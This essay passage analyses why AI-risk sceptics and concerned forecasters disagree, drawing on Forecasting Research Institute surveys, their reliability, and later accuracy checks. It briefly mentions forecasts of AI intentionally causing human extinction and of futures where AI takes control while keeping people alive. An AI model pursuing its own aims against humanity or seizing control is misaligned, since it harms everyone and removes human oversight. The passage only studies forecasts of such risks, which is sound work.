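Both groups relied on broad generalisations, so the split was not simply between arguments about AI in general and arguments about particular systems. Sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants argued that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones extinct. Their disagreement is closer to Hanson and Yudkowsky's quarrel over which category AI belongs to than to the restaurant example.

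According to Teshi, a concerned participant, sceptics treat survival as the default and multiply the chances of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people treat extinction as the default and multiply the chances of everything that must go right. If there are four steps, each with a 50% chance, the first method gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives about a 6% chance of survival. These results contradict each other, and neither calculation establishes which outcome should be the default.

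### A thousand years instead of 77

The best evidence for a mismatch came from a survey that one participant suggested. It covered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms: AI causing extinction, cutting the population by more than half, or making the typical person's life very bad, whether through misuse, accident or the AI's own aims.

| When the first of these harms occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
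|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40% chance of serious harm for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. (Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole span.) As 80,000 Hours wrote in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

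The disagreement looks like one about timing. Many sceptics seem to believe both that advanced AI may well cause serious harm eventually and that it probably won't do so this century. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected robots to improve slowly and some important tasks to keep needing people. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

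The longer period seems to have mattered more than the wider set of harms. The two groups' estimates of the chance of the wider set of harms before 2100 were still 27 percentage points apart, about the same gap as for existential catastrophe. Widening the set did shrink the ratio between their estimates from 250 to about five.

The two groups may have given similar estimates for the thousand-year period for different reasons. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, and the sceptics gave about 0.02%. The sceptics gave a somewhat higher chance than the concerned group did that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state. The survey didn't include separate estimates of each harm over the thousand years, so it isn't clear whether the groups' fears differed over that period too.

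On the original question, the groups' disagreement doesn't meet the first condition for a level mismatch, because 20% and 0.12% are rival forecasts of the same event. The survey suggests that they disagree partly about a linking premise, which is how quickly general dangers from advanced AI would turn into an actual catastrophe. Both groups knew they disagreed about this, but knowing it did little to bring their forecasts for 2100 closer.

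### Is the study reliable?

The organisers chose people for their disagreement, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about AI experts or superforecasters in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. This selection matters less for a study of why people disagree, but 11 people per group is too few to rank the cruxes reliably. When the researchers resampled their data to see how much the results depended on who took part, the order of most of the sceptics' questions appeared to be due to chance. The question about superforecasters ranked more consistently, placing above each of the others in about 75% of the samples.

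A critic could also object to the definition of catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. It left out futures in which AI takes control but keeps people alive, and one concerned participant lowered a forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to such futures. But a looser definition didn't remove the disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

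The conditional forecasts are a more serious weakness. One question described a scenario in which AI causes two disasters by 2030, the second much worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would put the risk of catastrophe at 37%. When the group spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, below the 25% they started with. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their estimates only slightly, but several later lowered their forecasts because politicians had begun to take AI seriously. The whole method depends on people being able to say what would change their minds, and they may be poor judges of that.

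The 5% figure is also for a single question. Nobody asked participants what they would believe if several cruxes came out the same way, which might change their views more. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that smaller groups, more time and in-person meetings might work better, and invited readers to propose stronger cruxes.

### Which side has forecast better since?

In 2025 the institute checked 38 of the short-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament, which covered AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, which gave little reason to trust one group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's.

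Both groups underestimated AI on one important question. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. AI reached that level that month. The experts' figure was close to the 8% Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. The experts' forecast was better, but one question can't outweigh the two groups' equal performance across 38 questions.

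One of the 2023 project's cruxes, also about mathematics, was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving at least one of a few famous problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 10%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the median expert in the institute's regular survey gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Such a success should hardly affect the dispute about risk. In 2023, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI succeeded and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's medians were 20% and about 24% respectively.

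Experts and superforecasters now have similar expectations about AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey in which both groups gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical parts of their jobs, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

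Strictly speaking, these are forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Asking people to predict a panel's opinion has caused confusion before. Readers objected to how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented a similar question about the pace of progress, and the institute revised the post and its report.

Respondents to the same survey rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The survey is not an adversarial collaboration, so the superforecasters may have been responding to events more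 than to the experts' arguments.

This doesn't show that the two camps from 2023 are converging on risk. The panel's experts include economists and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, and they weren't chosen for being worried about AI. A technology could also reach 9 on the scale without endangering anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check more of the 2022 forecasts in 2030. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it says it hopes to learn whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from those who don't.
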